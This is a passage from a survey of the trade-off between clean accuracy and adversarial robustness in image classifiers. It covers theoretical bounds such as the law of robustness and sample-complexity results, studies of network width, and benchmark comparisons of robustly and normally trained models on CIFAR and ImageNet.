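Three of the 73,257 SVHN training images were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy, and had to be set aside first. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than those in the table.

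Yang and colleagues then prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at budget r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered cat is at distance zero from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. After an attack of size r, it is at most r from the cats and at least r from the dogs. The score for each class changes gradually as the input moves.

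Their measurements therefore prove that some function classifies every image in these collections correctly, even under attack, but not that any function does so for every image the same cameras and subjects could produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that nearly identical images with different labels must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. From this they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

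The task of Tsipras and colleagues is a counterexample to this reasoning. Two examples with opposite labels differ on each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Across 10,000 features, at least one difference is almost certain to exceed 4. In a sample of 50,000 examples, the two classes would be more than 4 apart, over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Some function would therefore be accurate and robust on that sample, but no function with 99% clean accuracy can exceed 19% robust accuracy on new examples.

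Separation is easy to achieve in the ℓ∞ norm because two images count as far apart if a single pixel differs enough. Photographs of two different dogs would usually be separated too, so separation is weak evidence of whether a cat resembles a dog. The proof also uses a classifier with access to every possible member of each class. Its guarantee doesn't extend to a classifier that stores only the training images, because a new cat may be closer to a stored dog than to any stored cat.

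Yang and colleagues' rejection of that task as a description of image collections is better supported, since nobody has shown that photographs resemble it at the usual budgets. It is still unknown whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for the full distribution of images. Those who argue that one does usually point to human vision, as Nakkiran does. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile patterns that people ignore.

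The training experiments of Yang and colleagues show that current methods fall short in generalizing to new images. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, adversarial training produced a network that classified 99.8% of the training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network's hypothesis space evidently contains functions that are accurate and robust on the 50,000 training images, and adversarial training can find them.

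Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced that loss. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both rose, the network trained without dropout was not at the limit of what the task allows. Ordinary training with dropout still had the highest clean accuracy, at 96.7%. The accuracies under attack were measured with a 10-step PGD attack, so they are upper bounds.

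### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Networks that fit their training data closely usually fit some of its noise as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on the number of parameters that a system needs to do this without becoming steep. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant L of a function f, the smallest number for which

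|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (ℓ2 distance between x and x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. If the sign of f(x) decides the answer, every input has an ℓ2 margin of at least |f(x)|/L. A score of 1 guarantees a margin of 1 when L is 1, but only 1/7 when L is 7.

Suppose a function has p adjustable parameters and fits n noisy training points with d inputs each. Fitting means here that its average squared error on the training points is lower than the variance of the noise, so the function must have absorbed some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

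√(nd/p)

The formula omits logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how far the error is below the noise level. It applies to inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images of d = 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. Up to constants, the formula gives about 7 for a model with one million parameters and 28 for one with 60,000, or one per image. It falls to 1 only at 47 million parameters. Smooth fitting needs about d times as many parameters as ordinary fitting, which needs about one per training point.

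The proof is a counting argument that assumes isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional Gaussian distributions and of points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has almost the same output for nearly all inputs. But to match random labels of +1 and −1, the function's output has to differ widely between inputs. For one fixed function, the probability of matching a training point whose label is the one farther from its usual output is at most about exp(−d/L²), so the probability of matching all n points is about exp(−nd/L²). A system with p parameters of limited size can produce roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so for any of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law, which is that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

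The limit is nearly the best possible. A sum of smooth bumps, one of the right height at each training point, fits all the points and takes n(d + 1) parameters to store the positions and heights. With high probability, the points are far enough apart for the bumps to have gentle slopes.

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption for photographs. Bubeck and Sellke note that a weaker condition, a Poincaré inequality, would give a bound of order n√d/p. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) assume neither condition and prove a bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution over a bounded region. They also prove that the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d) for any number of parameters. The table gives all four bounds for the dimensions of MNIST, ignoring constants.

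| Assumption about the inputs | Lower bound on L | One million parameters | Ten million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Poincaré inequality | n√d/p | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| Bounded region | √(n/p) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Bounded region, model of any size | n^(1/d) | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Without isoperimetry, the law may require only about one parameter per training point, which most image networks easily exceed. Wu and colleagues consider this more consistent with practice, since networks with about a million parameters can fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 robustly. The last bound in the table matters when the training set is very large relative to the number of inputs. With two inputs and 60,000 points, the bound is 245, because so many noisy points in a small space must include close neighbours with very different labels. Peng and Yang's curse of sample size has the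 same cause.

Bubeck and Sellke suggest that for real images d should be an "effective dimension", since photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. On that basis, they estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robustly trained networks of the time. They call this discussion "highly speculative". The law uses the ℓ2 norm, while most experiments use ℓ∞. It concerns the fit to training data, not robust accuracy on new inputs. It also constrains the steepest slope over all inputs, which might occur far from any realistic image.

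A developer can avoid the law by stopping training before the network fits the noise. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small network is subject to almost the same limit. Adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't ensure that training finds one, because a network with 47 million parameters can still represent extremely steep functions.

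Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between their law and robustness on new data as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards solving it. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, an attack of ℓ2 size ρ can change its output by at most Lρ. A function with a mean squared training error of R therefore has an error of at most (√R + Lρ)² on attacked training data. On new data, no function can have an expected squared error below the noise variance σ², with or without an attack. Hence

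error under attack on new data − error under attack on training data ≥ σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

For example, with σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. The gap is at least 0.16, so a smooth function that has fit the noise looks more robust on the training data than it is on new data.

The noise alone causes this gap. Without an attack, the same formula gives a larger minimum, 0.21, so the inequality does not explain why attacks make generalisation harder. More and colleagues also derive the n^(1/d) bound from a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. When they restrict the analysis to functions with small error, the bound on the Lipschitz constant changes with the size of the attack.

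### Learning from outside the original class

A hypothesis space may contain a perfectly robust function that a learner cannot identify from examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that some tasks require an improper learner, meaning one that may return any function, including one outside the hypothesis space. A proper learner always returns a function from the space.

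The distinction matters little in ordinary learning. A standard measure of a space's richness is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. If that number is finite, a proper learner succeeds with enough data by choosing the function with the fewest training errors. Under attack, this method can fail even when the VC dimension is 1.

An invented example, modelled on their proof, has 300 widely spaced inputs, all with the correct label +1. Every function in the space labels all 300 correctly, but for exactly 100 of them it gives a wrong answer at a nearby point within the attacker's reach. The space contains one such function for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two functions are wrong at the same point. The data come from only 200 of the inputs, so the function whose wrong answers lie near the other 100 is perfectly robust on the data.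 A learner with 100 training examples has seen at most 100 of those 200 inputs.

A proper learner must choose a function with 100 vulnerable inputs. It can keep these away from the training inputs, but it cannot determine which other inputs occur in the data. On average, at least 50 of the 100 will occur in the data, which gives a robust error of at least 25%. An improper learner can return the function that answers +1 everywhere, which has no errors. This function is simpler than any member of the original space, so the benefit comes from being allowed to choose outside that space, not from added complexity.

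Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such constructions into a single space that no proper learner can learn robustly, however much data it has. They also prove that an improper learner succeeds for every space with a finite VC dimension. The amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with that dimension, so the guarantee may have little practical use.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that the shortage of data can be decisive even when the learner may return any classifier. Their task resembles Nakkiran's second one. All but one of the features are random values of +1 or −1, and an unknown rule assigns a label to each combination of these values. The last feature has the same sign as the label but is tiny. A learner that uses only this feature has perfect clean accuracy, and a classifier that applies the rule is perfectly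 robust.

To learn the rule, the learner must see every combination, because the label of one gives no information about the others. The 22 strong features have about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker sets the tiny feature to zero, the learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. Nakkiran's second task was hard because the robust classifier had to be enormous. Here a table of 4.2 million entries would be enough, but the training data contain too few of the entries to fill it.

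Real images are unlikely to follow such an arbitrary rule, and Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also prove that enough data always suffices if the inputs lie in a bounded region and some classifier is robust at an ℓ∞ budget δ. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training example then reaches 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2, given 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and δ = 0.1, that number is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros.

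## A network that grows wider

A wider network has more neurons in each layer but the same number of layers. The extra width lets the network represent more functions without lowering the best robust accuracy it can achieve, but studies disagree about whether wider networks are more or less robust after training. Much of the disagreement concerns overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than training examples.

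### Small networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for MNIST digits and repeatedly doubled its size. The first layer of the starting network had two filters, which are small windows of weights that slide across the image. The second layer had four, and a layer of 64 neurons followed. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

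Ordinary training could make even small networks accurate. Adversarial training against PGD made the small networks give the same answer for every image. No attack can change that answer, but it is right for only about one digit in ten. Larger networks learned to classify attacked digits, and their loss on attacked images kept falling as they grew.

Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but under an ℓ∞ attack the classifier has to separate the squares that surround those points. This can require a much more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

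On CIFAR-10, with adversarial training at 8/255, widening a ResNet's layers tenfold raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%. Clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points and robust accuracy by only 2.1, so boundary error grew from 35.7% to 41.5%.

### Random-features regression

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculate the effect of width exactly for a simpler model. Random-features regression uses a two-layer network in which training adjusts only the second layer. Each of the N neurons in the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random weight vector of length 1, replaces a negative result with zero, and subtracts a constant so that its output averages zero. If σ stands for the last two operations, the prediction is

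f(x) = θ₁σ(w₁·x) + … + θ_Nσ(w_N·x)

and training chooses only the θs. The number of parameters can therefore grow while the number of inputs, d, stays the same. In a linear model, by contrast, every new parameter needs a new input.

Each label is a linear function of the inputs, β·x, plus random noise with variance τ². The vector β has length 1, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. The attacker can move x by a distance of up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. Hassani and Javanmard let the number of training examples n, the number of inputs d and the number of neurons N all grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. Random fluctuations then average out, and the error of the adversarially trained model converges to a value they can compute by solving a small optimisation problem. Simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples closely matched the theory.

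In this limit, the attacker can increase the absolute error on almost every example by nearly the same amount, a, which is ε times the slope of the learned function. If s² is the expected squared error on clean inputs, then

error under attack = s² + 2√(2/π) · s · a + a²

Suppose ε is 0.1. A function with a clean error of 0.80 and a slope of 1 has an error of 0.95 under attack. Another function has a lower clean error, 0.75, but a slope of 3, and its error under attack is 1.25.

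Adding neurons can raise the error under attack because adversarial training minimises the error only on attacked training examples. With more neurons, the model can fit those examples more closely, including their noise, but the resulting function may be steep elsewhere. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a model with few parameters may miss the training points but have a gentle slope. This is consistent with the law of robustness, which describes how many parameters are needed to fit noisy data smoothly but does not imply that such a fit is desirable.

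Their curves show how the error under attack changes as N/n, the number of neurons per training example, increases:

| Attack budget | Examples per input (n/d) | Effect of adding neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 3 | Error peaks at N = n, then falls, and is lowest at infinite width |
| Up to 0.5, no label noise | 3 | Error is lowest at a finite width above N = n, then rises |
| 1 or more | 3 | Error rises to a peak beyond N = n, then falls, but stays above that of predicting zero |
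| 0.1, lowest noise level plotted | 100 or 1,000 | Error rises throughout |

The peak moves to larger widths as the attack gets stronger, presumably because fitting a whole neighbourhood around each example takes more parameters than fitting the example alone.

The third row is less surprising given that, at ε = 1, the attacker can shift the output of the true function β·x by 1. Without label noise, the true function therefore has an error of 1 under attack, the same as predicting zero. With a noise variance of 0.5, its error is 2.63, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero. The last row is stronger evidence against width. At ε = 0.1 and the same noise variance, the true function has an error of only 0.62 under attack, so it is possible to do much better than predicting zero. With 100 examples per input, a model with one neuron for every ten examples still has ten neurons per input, which is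 plenty for a linear function.

These results apply to training without a penalty on large weights, and they count an attack as successful even when it changes the correct output along with the prediction. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) address both limitations. They measure the damage from "consistent" attacks, which leave the true score unchanged, and tune both the weight penalty and the budget used in training.

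In their model, d hidden variables determine the label, and a linear classifier receives p features derived from them. Once p exceeds d, the additional features contain only noise. Over the range they plot, adding features slightly raised the boundary error from consistent attacks but lowered the total error under those attacks, because clean error fell by more. As p grows without limit, both trends reverse. The classifier's score loses its correlation with the true one, so clean accuracy declines towards chance. Whether widening the model seems to help therefore depends on the measure and on how wide the model already is. A trained two-layer network showed the same qualitative trends.

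The attacker in this model changes only the hidden variables, so weights on the noise features do not help the attack. An attacker who could change the features directly could exploit those weights, as with the pixels that Bai and colleagues inserted.

### Retuning the robustness penalty

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, studied width in full image networks. They write the loss for adversarial training as

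average of [ loss on x + λ · (largest increase in loss within the budget) ]

With λ = 1, the clean loss cancels out, leaving only the loss on the attacked input, as in ordinary adversarial training. A higher λ puts more weight on stable predictions. The tuning parameter in TRADES has the same effect.

They also define perturbation stability as the share of inputs for which the network's answer stays the same under every permitted change, whether that answer is right or wrong. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if the answer is correct and stable.

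The main experiment used TRADES on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a 34-layer network at its basic width and at 5 and 10 times that width. The first three rows of the table use λ = 6, the value that earlier work had tuned on smaller networks. The last three use the value that gave each width its highest robust accuracy under PGD. Boundary error is the difference between clean and robust accuracy.

| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Stability |
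|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 28.45% | 69.33% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 54.45% | 29.99% | 68.27% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 30.72% | 67.25% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78% | 48.01% | 25.77% | 71.92% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59% | 55.61% | 25.98% | 72.00% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21% | 56.43% | 25.78% | 72.04% |

At λ = 6, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy by 8.6 points but robust accuracy by only 6.4, and stability fell by 2.1. Between widths 5 and 10, robust accuracy fell slightly, though by less than the variation between runs. With λ retuned, boundary error was about 26% at every width, so nearly all the gain in clean accuracy carried over to robust accuracy. The widest network beat the narrowest by 8.4 points on both measures.

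Ordinary adversarial training was even more sensitive to λ. At width 10, raising λ from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.62% to 85.41%. The highest value tested was 2, so a higher one might have done better.

Wu and colleagues argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy follows from the two. Stability is a useful diagnostic but a poor goal, because a network that always gives the same answer, like the collapsed MNIST networks, is perfectly stable. A network can also be stable on inputs it misclassifies, and losing that stability does no harm. At λ = 6, the narrowest network gave stable but wrong answers on 21.5% of test images, and the widest on 13.1%.

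Tuning λ separately for each width takes a lot of compute. Trying six values on the widest network took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues cut this to 50 by tuning λ on a very narrow network and recording the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness penalty at the end of training. They then adjust λ continually while training a wide network to keep that ratio. The method reached 56.46% robust accuracy, about the same as the full search.

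### Ordinary training and failed attacks

All of these networks had adversarial training. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of width under ordinary training. They suspected that some of the contradictory results came from attacks that had not worked properly. If PGD misses adversarial examples more often on large networks, those networks will look more robust than they are.

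*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that adding filters to a network appeared to improve its resistance to several gradient-based attacks. Its resistance to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for a perturbation as a different optimisation problem, did not really improve.

Gupta and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD at a range of budgets, then repeated the test with AutoAttack. A diagnostic tool that checks for six known signs of a failed attack found none. Wider networks had lower error rates under both attacks.

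The checks rule out the known failures, though a better attack could still exist. The error rates also include images that the networks misclassified without any attack, and wider networks made fewer of those mistakes. That difference cannot explain the whole advantage, because robustness kept improving at widths where clean accuracy had stopped rising. The advantage must lie mainly at small budgets, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255. The team kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy over 1,000 passes through the data, which has much the same effect as stopping early. The results therefore do not show how wide networks behave once they have fitted every training example.

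*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend across 36 existing vision models, with attack success rate falling by an average of 13.4% for each tenfold increase in model size. The models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not account for all of the reduction.

Wider adversarially trained networks kept their advantage under stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues also used FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Accuracy under FAB was 44.31% for the narrowest network at λ = 6 and 54.06% for the widest at λ = 18. This 9.8-point gap is larger than the 8.4-point gap between the same two networks under PGD. Retuning the widest network by raising λ from 6 to 18 helped less under FAB, adding 1.4 points compared with 2.1 under PGD.

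### Training time, initialisation and depth

A very wide network can be robust or extremely vulnerable depending on when training stops. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for regression with networks of unlimited width. With early stopping, the error under attack shrinks as fast as any method can achieve as the training set grows. For the smoothest exact fit, the one with the smallest norm, the error under attack grows without limit. The theory treats the network as a fixed kernel method, meaning that training barely changes the features its neurons compute.

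The starting weights also affect robustness. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives a bound on vulnerability that depends on the size of the starting weights and the number of passes through the data. More passes can improve clean accuracy while making the network less robust.

Wu and colleagues use the same kind of theory to explain why stability falls with width. They prove that the slope of the loss is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. This upper bound allows wider networks to be steeper but does not prove that they are. Their measurements during adversarial training give more direct evidence, since wider networks generally had steeper slopes.

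Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, obtain a different bound for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. They measure how much a small random perturbation changes the output on average. For a common choice of starting weights and one output, their bound is of order

√(L³m) · e^(−m/L³) + 1

where L is the number of layers. As m grows, the square root dominates at first and the bound rises. The exponential then takes over, and the bound falls to a constant. Ignoring constants, the peak is at m = L³/2, or 500 neurons per layer in a ten-layer network. In experiments on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384, sensitivity did rise and then fall at all five depths tested. Two-layer networks that started with much smaller weights, which training then changed substantially, became less sensitive as width increased throughout the range.

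The effect of depth in this theory depends on how the weights are initialised. He initialisation, which is standard for ReLU networks, gives the random weights a variance of 2/m, and the bound worsens with depth. LeCun initialisation uses a variance of 1/m, and the bound shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional layer, or by a factor of 16 over eight layers.

This apparent benefit of depth may not widen margins. In the ReLU networks that Zhu and colleagues study, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant multiplies the score and its slope by the same constant. The smaller starting weights therefore reduce the score and the slope by the same factor, which leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged at the start of training. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with LeCun initialisation are hard to train, because the signal weakens at every layer.

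## Image classifiers compared on public benchmarks

Researchers have trained hundreds of image classifiers on the same few public datasets, so they can look for a trade-off by comparing finished models instead of altering one model at a time. They can check whether ordinary classifiers became easier to fool as their clean accuracy rose, and measure how much clean accuracy adversarially trained classifiers lose.

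### Eighteen ordinary classifiers

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares 18 models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. None of the models was trained on adversarial examples. They date from 2012 to 2017 and belong to seven architecture families. Clean accuracy is 56.9% for AlexNet, the oldest model, and 82.7% for NASNet, whose layout came from an automated search.

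The team drew 1,000 test photographs and attacked each model on those it classified correctly. For each photograph they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest change that made the model choose it. Nearly every attack succeeded, so they compared the models by the average size of the change, or distortion. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they fitted this line:

ℓ∞ distortion = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(clean error)

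The line gives a distortion of 0.038 at AlexNet's error, or about 10 of the 255 steps of a colour channel, and 0.011 at NASNet's, or about 3 steps. Each time clean error halves, the distortion falls by 0.02.

This fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted the line to only the six models on the Pareto frontier, which no other model beat on both accuracy and distortion. Among such models, a more accurate one must have a lower distortion, or it would beat the less accurate one on both counts, so the line had to slope downwards. The line also reaches zero distortion at a clean accuracy of 88%, and ordinary ImageNet models have since reached 91%.

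Accuracy alone does not explain the results for the other twelve models. One of the MobileNets, a family designed for phones, has 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, but was among the easiest models to fool, while AlexNet was the hardest. Size does not explain the differences either. ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters, almost exactly as many as AlexNet, but was easier to fool.

Models from the same family had similar robustness, and in three families (ResNet, DenseNet and Inception) the deeper models needed slightly larger ℓ∞ distortions to be fooled. Deeper models in these families are also generally more accurate, with the three ResNets ranging from 75.6% to 77.8%. Accuracy and robustness therefore tended to rise together within these families, and the decline in robustness with higher accuracy appears mainly between families. Most adversarial examples fooled only models from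 the family they were made for, although those made for the VGG family often fooled models from other families.

Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 327 photographs that all 18 models classified correctly, to check whether accurate models seemed fragile only because they were also attacked on harder photographs, which weaker models were not attacked on because they misclassified them. The ℓ2 line had nearly the same slope as before. They suggest that a model that learns to tell dog breeds apart becomes sensitive to fine detail, which an attacker can exploit. But the trend also appeared when the attack aimed at the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which was almost always unrelated to the correct one, so confusion between similar classes cannot be the whole explanation.

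Comparing one architecture at different stages of training avoids the differences between architecture families. *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison, using ordinary training on CIFAR-10. After one pass through the data, a ResNet had 70.4% clean accuracy and 10.7% accuracy under PGD. Both had risen after five passes, to 83.0% and 14.2%, but after 50 passes clean accuracy was 86.9% and accuracy under PGD was 1.5%. On MNIST, two of three networks ended with higher clean and robust accuracy.

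These mixed results do not fit the paper's claim that the trade-off is inevitable. Its argument applies an inequality from quantum mechanics to a network's loss function. The inequality holds for any suitably normalised function, whether the network is accurate, robust, both or neither, so it cannot show that accuracy and robustness conflict.

### Models trained on billions of images

Newer models learn from far more data. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six kinds of attack, including random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, blur and noise, and artistic renderings of the same objects. None of the attacks used the model's gradients, and the researchers set no limit on how much an attack could change an image.

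Attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. The fitted line falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest. However, the models with more data also tended to have more parameters. When the researchers fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in model size lowered attack success by 12.5 points and a tenfold increase in data by only 0.46. These separate estimates are imprecise because they come from 36 models in which size and data rise together.

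The choice of images also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images nearly matched it. Among CLIP-family models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

These results do not contradict the decline that Su and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. A coloured pattern laid over a photograph is the same for every model, whereas a gradient attack is computed for each model to exploit its weakest direction. As with random noise, a model can tolerate large changes from such patterns and still have narrow margins. Zimmerli and colleagues say that gradient-based attacks still need to be tested.

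A ResNet-50 trained on images overlaid with geometric patterns was also robust to patterns of new shapes, sizes and orientations, but not to patterns in new colours. Six volunteers, choosing between ten classes, stayed above 93% accuracy even under the heaviest overlay. The best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people could still identify.

### What adversarial training costs

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy of a comparable model trained normally. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for 186 adversarially trained models listed on RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is, on average, than that of the normally trained models.

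| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer because it comes closer to changing only the training method. The best ordinary models often have newer architectures, and some were trained on very large external datasets. Most robust CIFAR-10 models are WideResNets, which do not reach 99.5% clean accuracy even with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, matching the architectures removes more than a third of the 12-point gap.

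For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published score for the exact architecture and used a related one. For example, Bunzel compared a 70-layer WideResNet with a narrower 40-layer one. The smaller network is probably less accurate than an ordinary 70-layer version would be, which would make the loss in clean accuracy look too small. At least a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also trained on extra data, which has the same effect.

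With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, 4.0 under the ℓ2 attack, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on ten models.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.6%, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best score by an ordinary model rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap fell from 25 points to just under 14. On CIFAR-10, it fell from about 12 points to 8 over the same years.

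### The highest scores

The next table lists the leading robust models and, for comparison, the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model in Bunzel's data.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, leading robust model | Its robust accuracy | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

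The two CIFAR leaders top the RobustBench rankings, which are based on adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack, and this affects the order. Bunzel, who uses AutoAttack alone, names a different model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% robust accuracy. That model is the current leader with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. An adaptive attack, using the same idea that Athalye and colleagues applied to rounding, lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

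On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, an adaptive attack also reduced a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, below that of the original network. The ImageNet leader also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy may be a few points lower.

### Robustness needs more examples

The gap is widest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, so this comparison alone doesn't show that a shortage of data widens the gap, but there are theoretical reasons to suspect it does.

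In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study a task with two classes and d features. Each feature is very noisy, and its average for one class is the negative of its average for the other. A learner that knew these averages could classify both clean and attacked inputs almost perfectly, but it has to estimate them from examples.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 6. The learner does not know which class has the positive average on which feature. It multiplies each training example by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the mean of the results as its weights. Against an attacker who can change every feature by 0.5, its accuracy is roughly as follows:

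| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.9% |

With one training example, each weight is the true value of +1 or −1 plus an error of typical size 6. On a clean input the errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so even these poor weights classify well. The attacker's effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors add up. More examples shrink the errors and widen the margin.

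Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method avoids the problem. In their version of the task, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robustness at budget ε requires on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof considers the best estimate of the class averages possible from the training data. If examples are few, this estimate is small on every feature, so the attacker can subtract it from the inputs of one class and add it to those of the other while staying within the budget. The two classes then can't be told apart using only the training data.

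The need for extra data depends on the task. When every clean feature is exactly +1 or −1, rounding undoes the attack, as in Nakkiran's example, and one training sample is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues added a similar thresholding layer to networks for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, and the networks needed far fewer training images to reach the same robustness. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference.

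Their other experiments agree with the theory. As Yang and colleagues also found, an adversarially trained network fit the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

### Correct extra examples can do harm

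Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding perturbed images with correct labels, as adversarial training does, can raise clean error even when a perfect predictor exists and the learner can represent it. A shortage of data explains this loss less easily than it explains low robust accuracy, because one would expect more correct examples to help.

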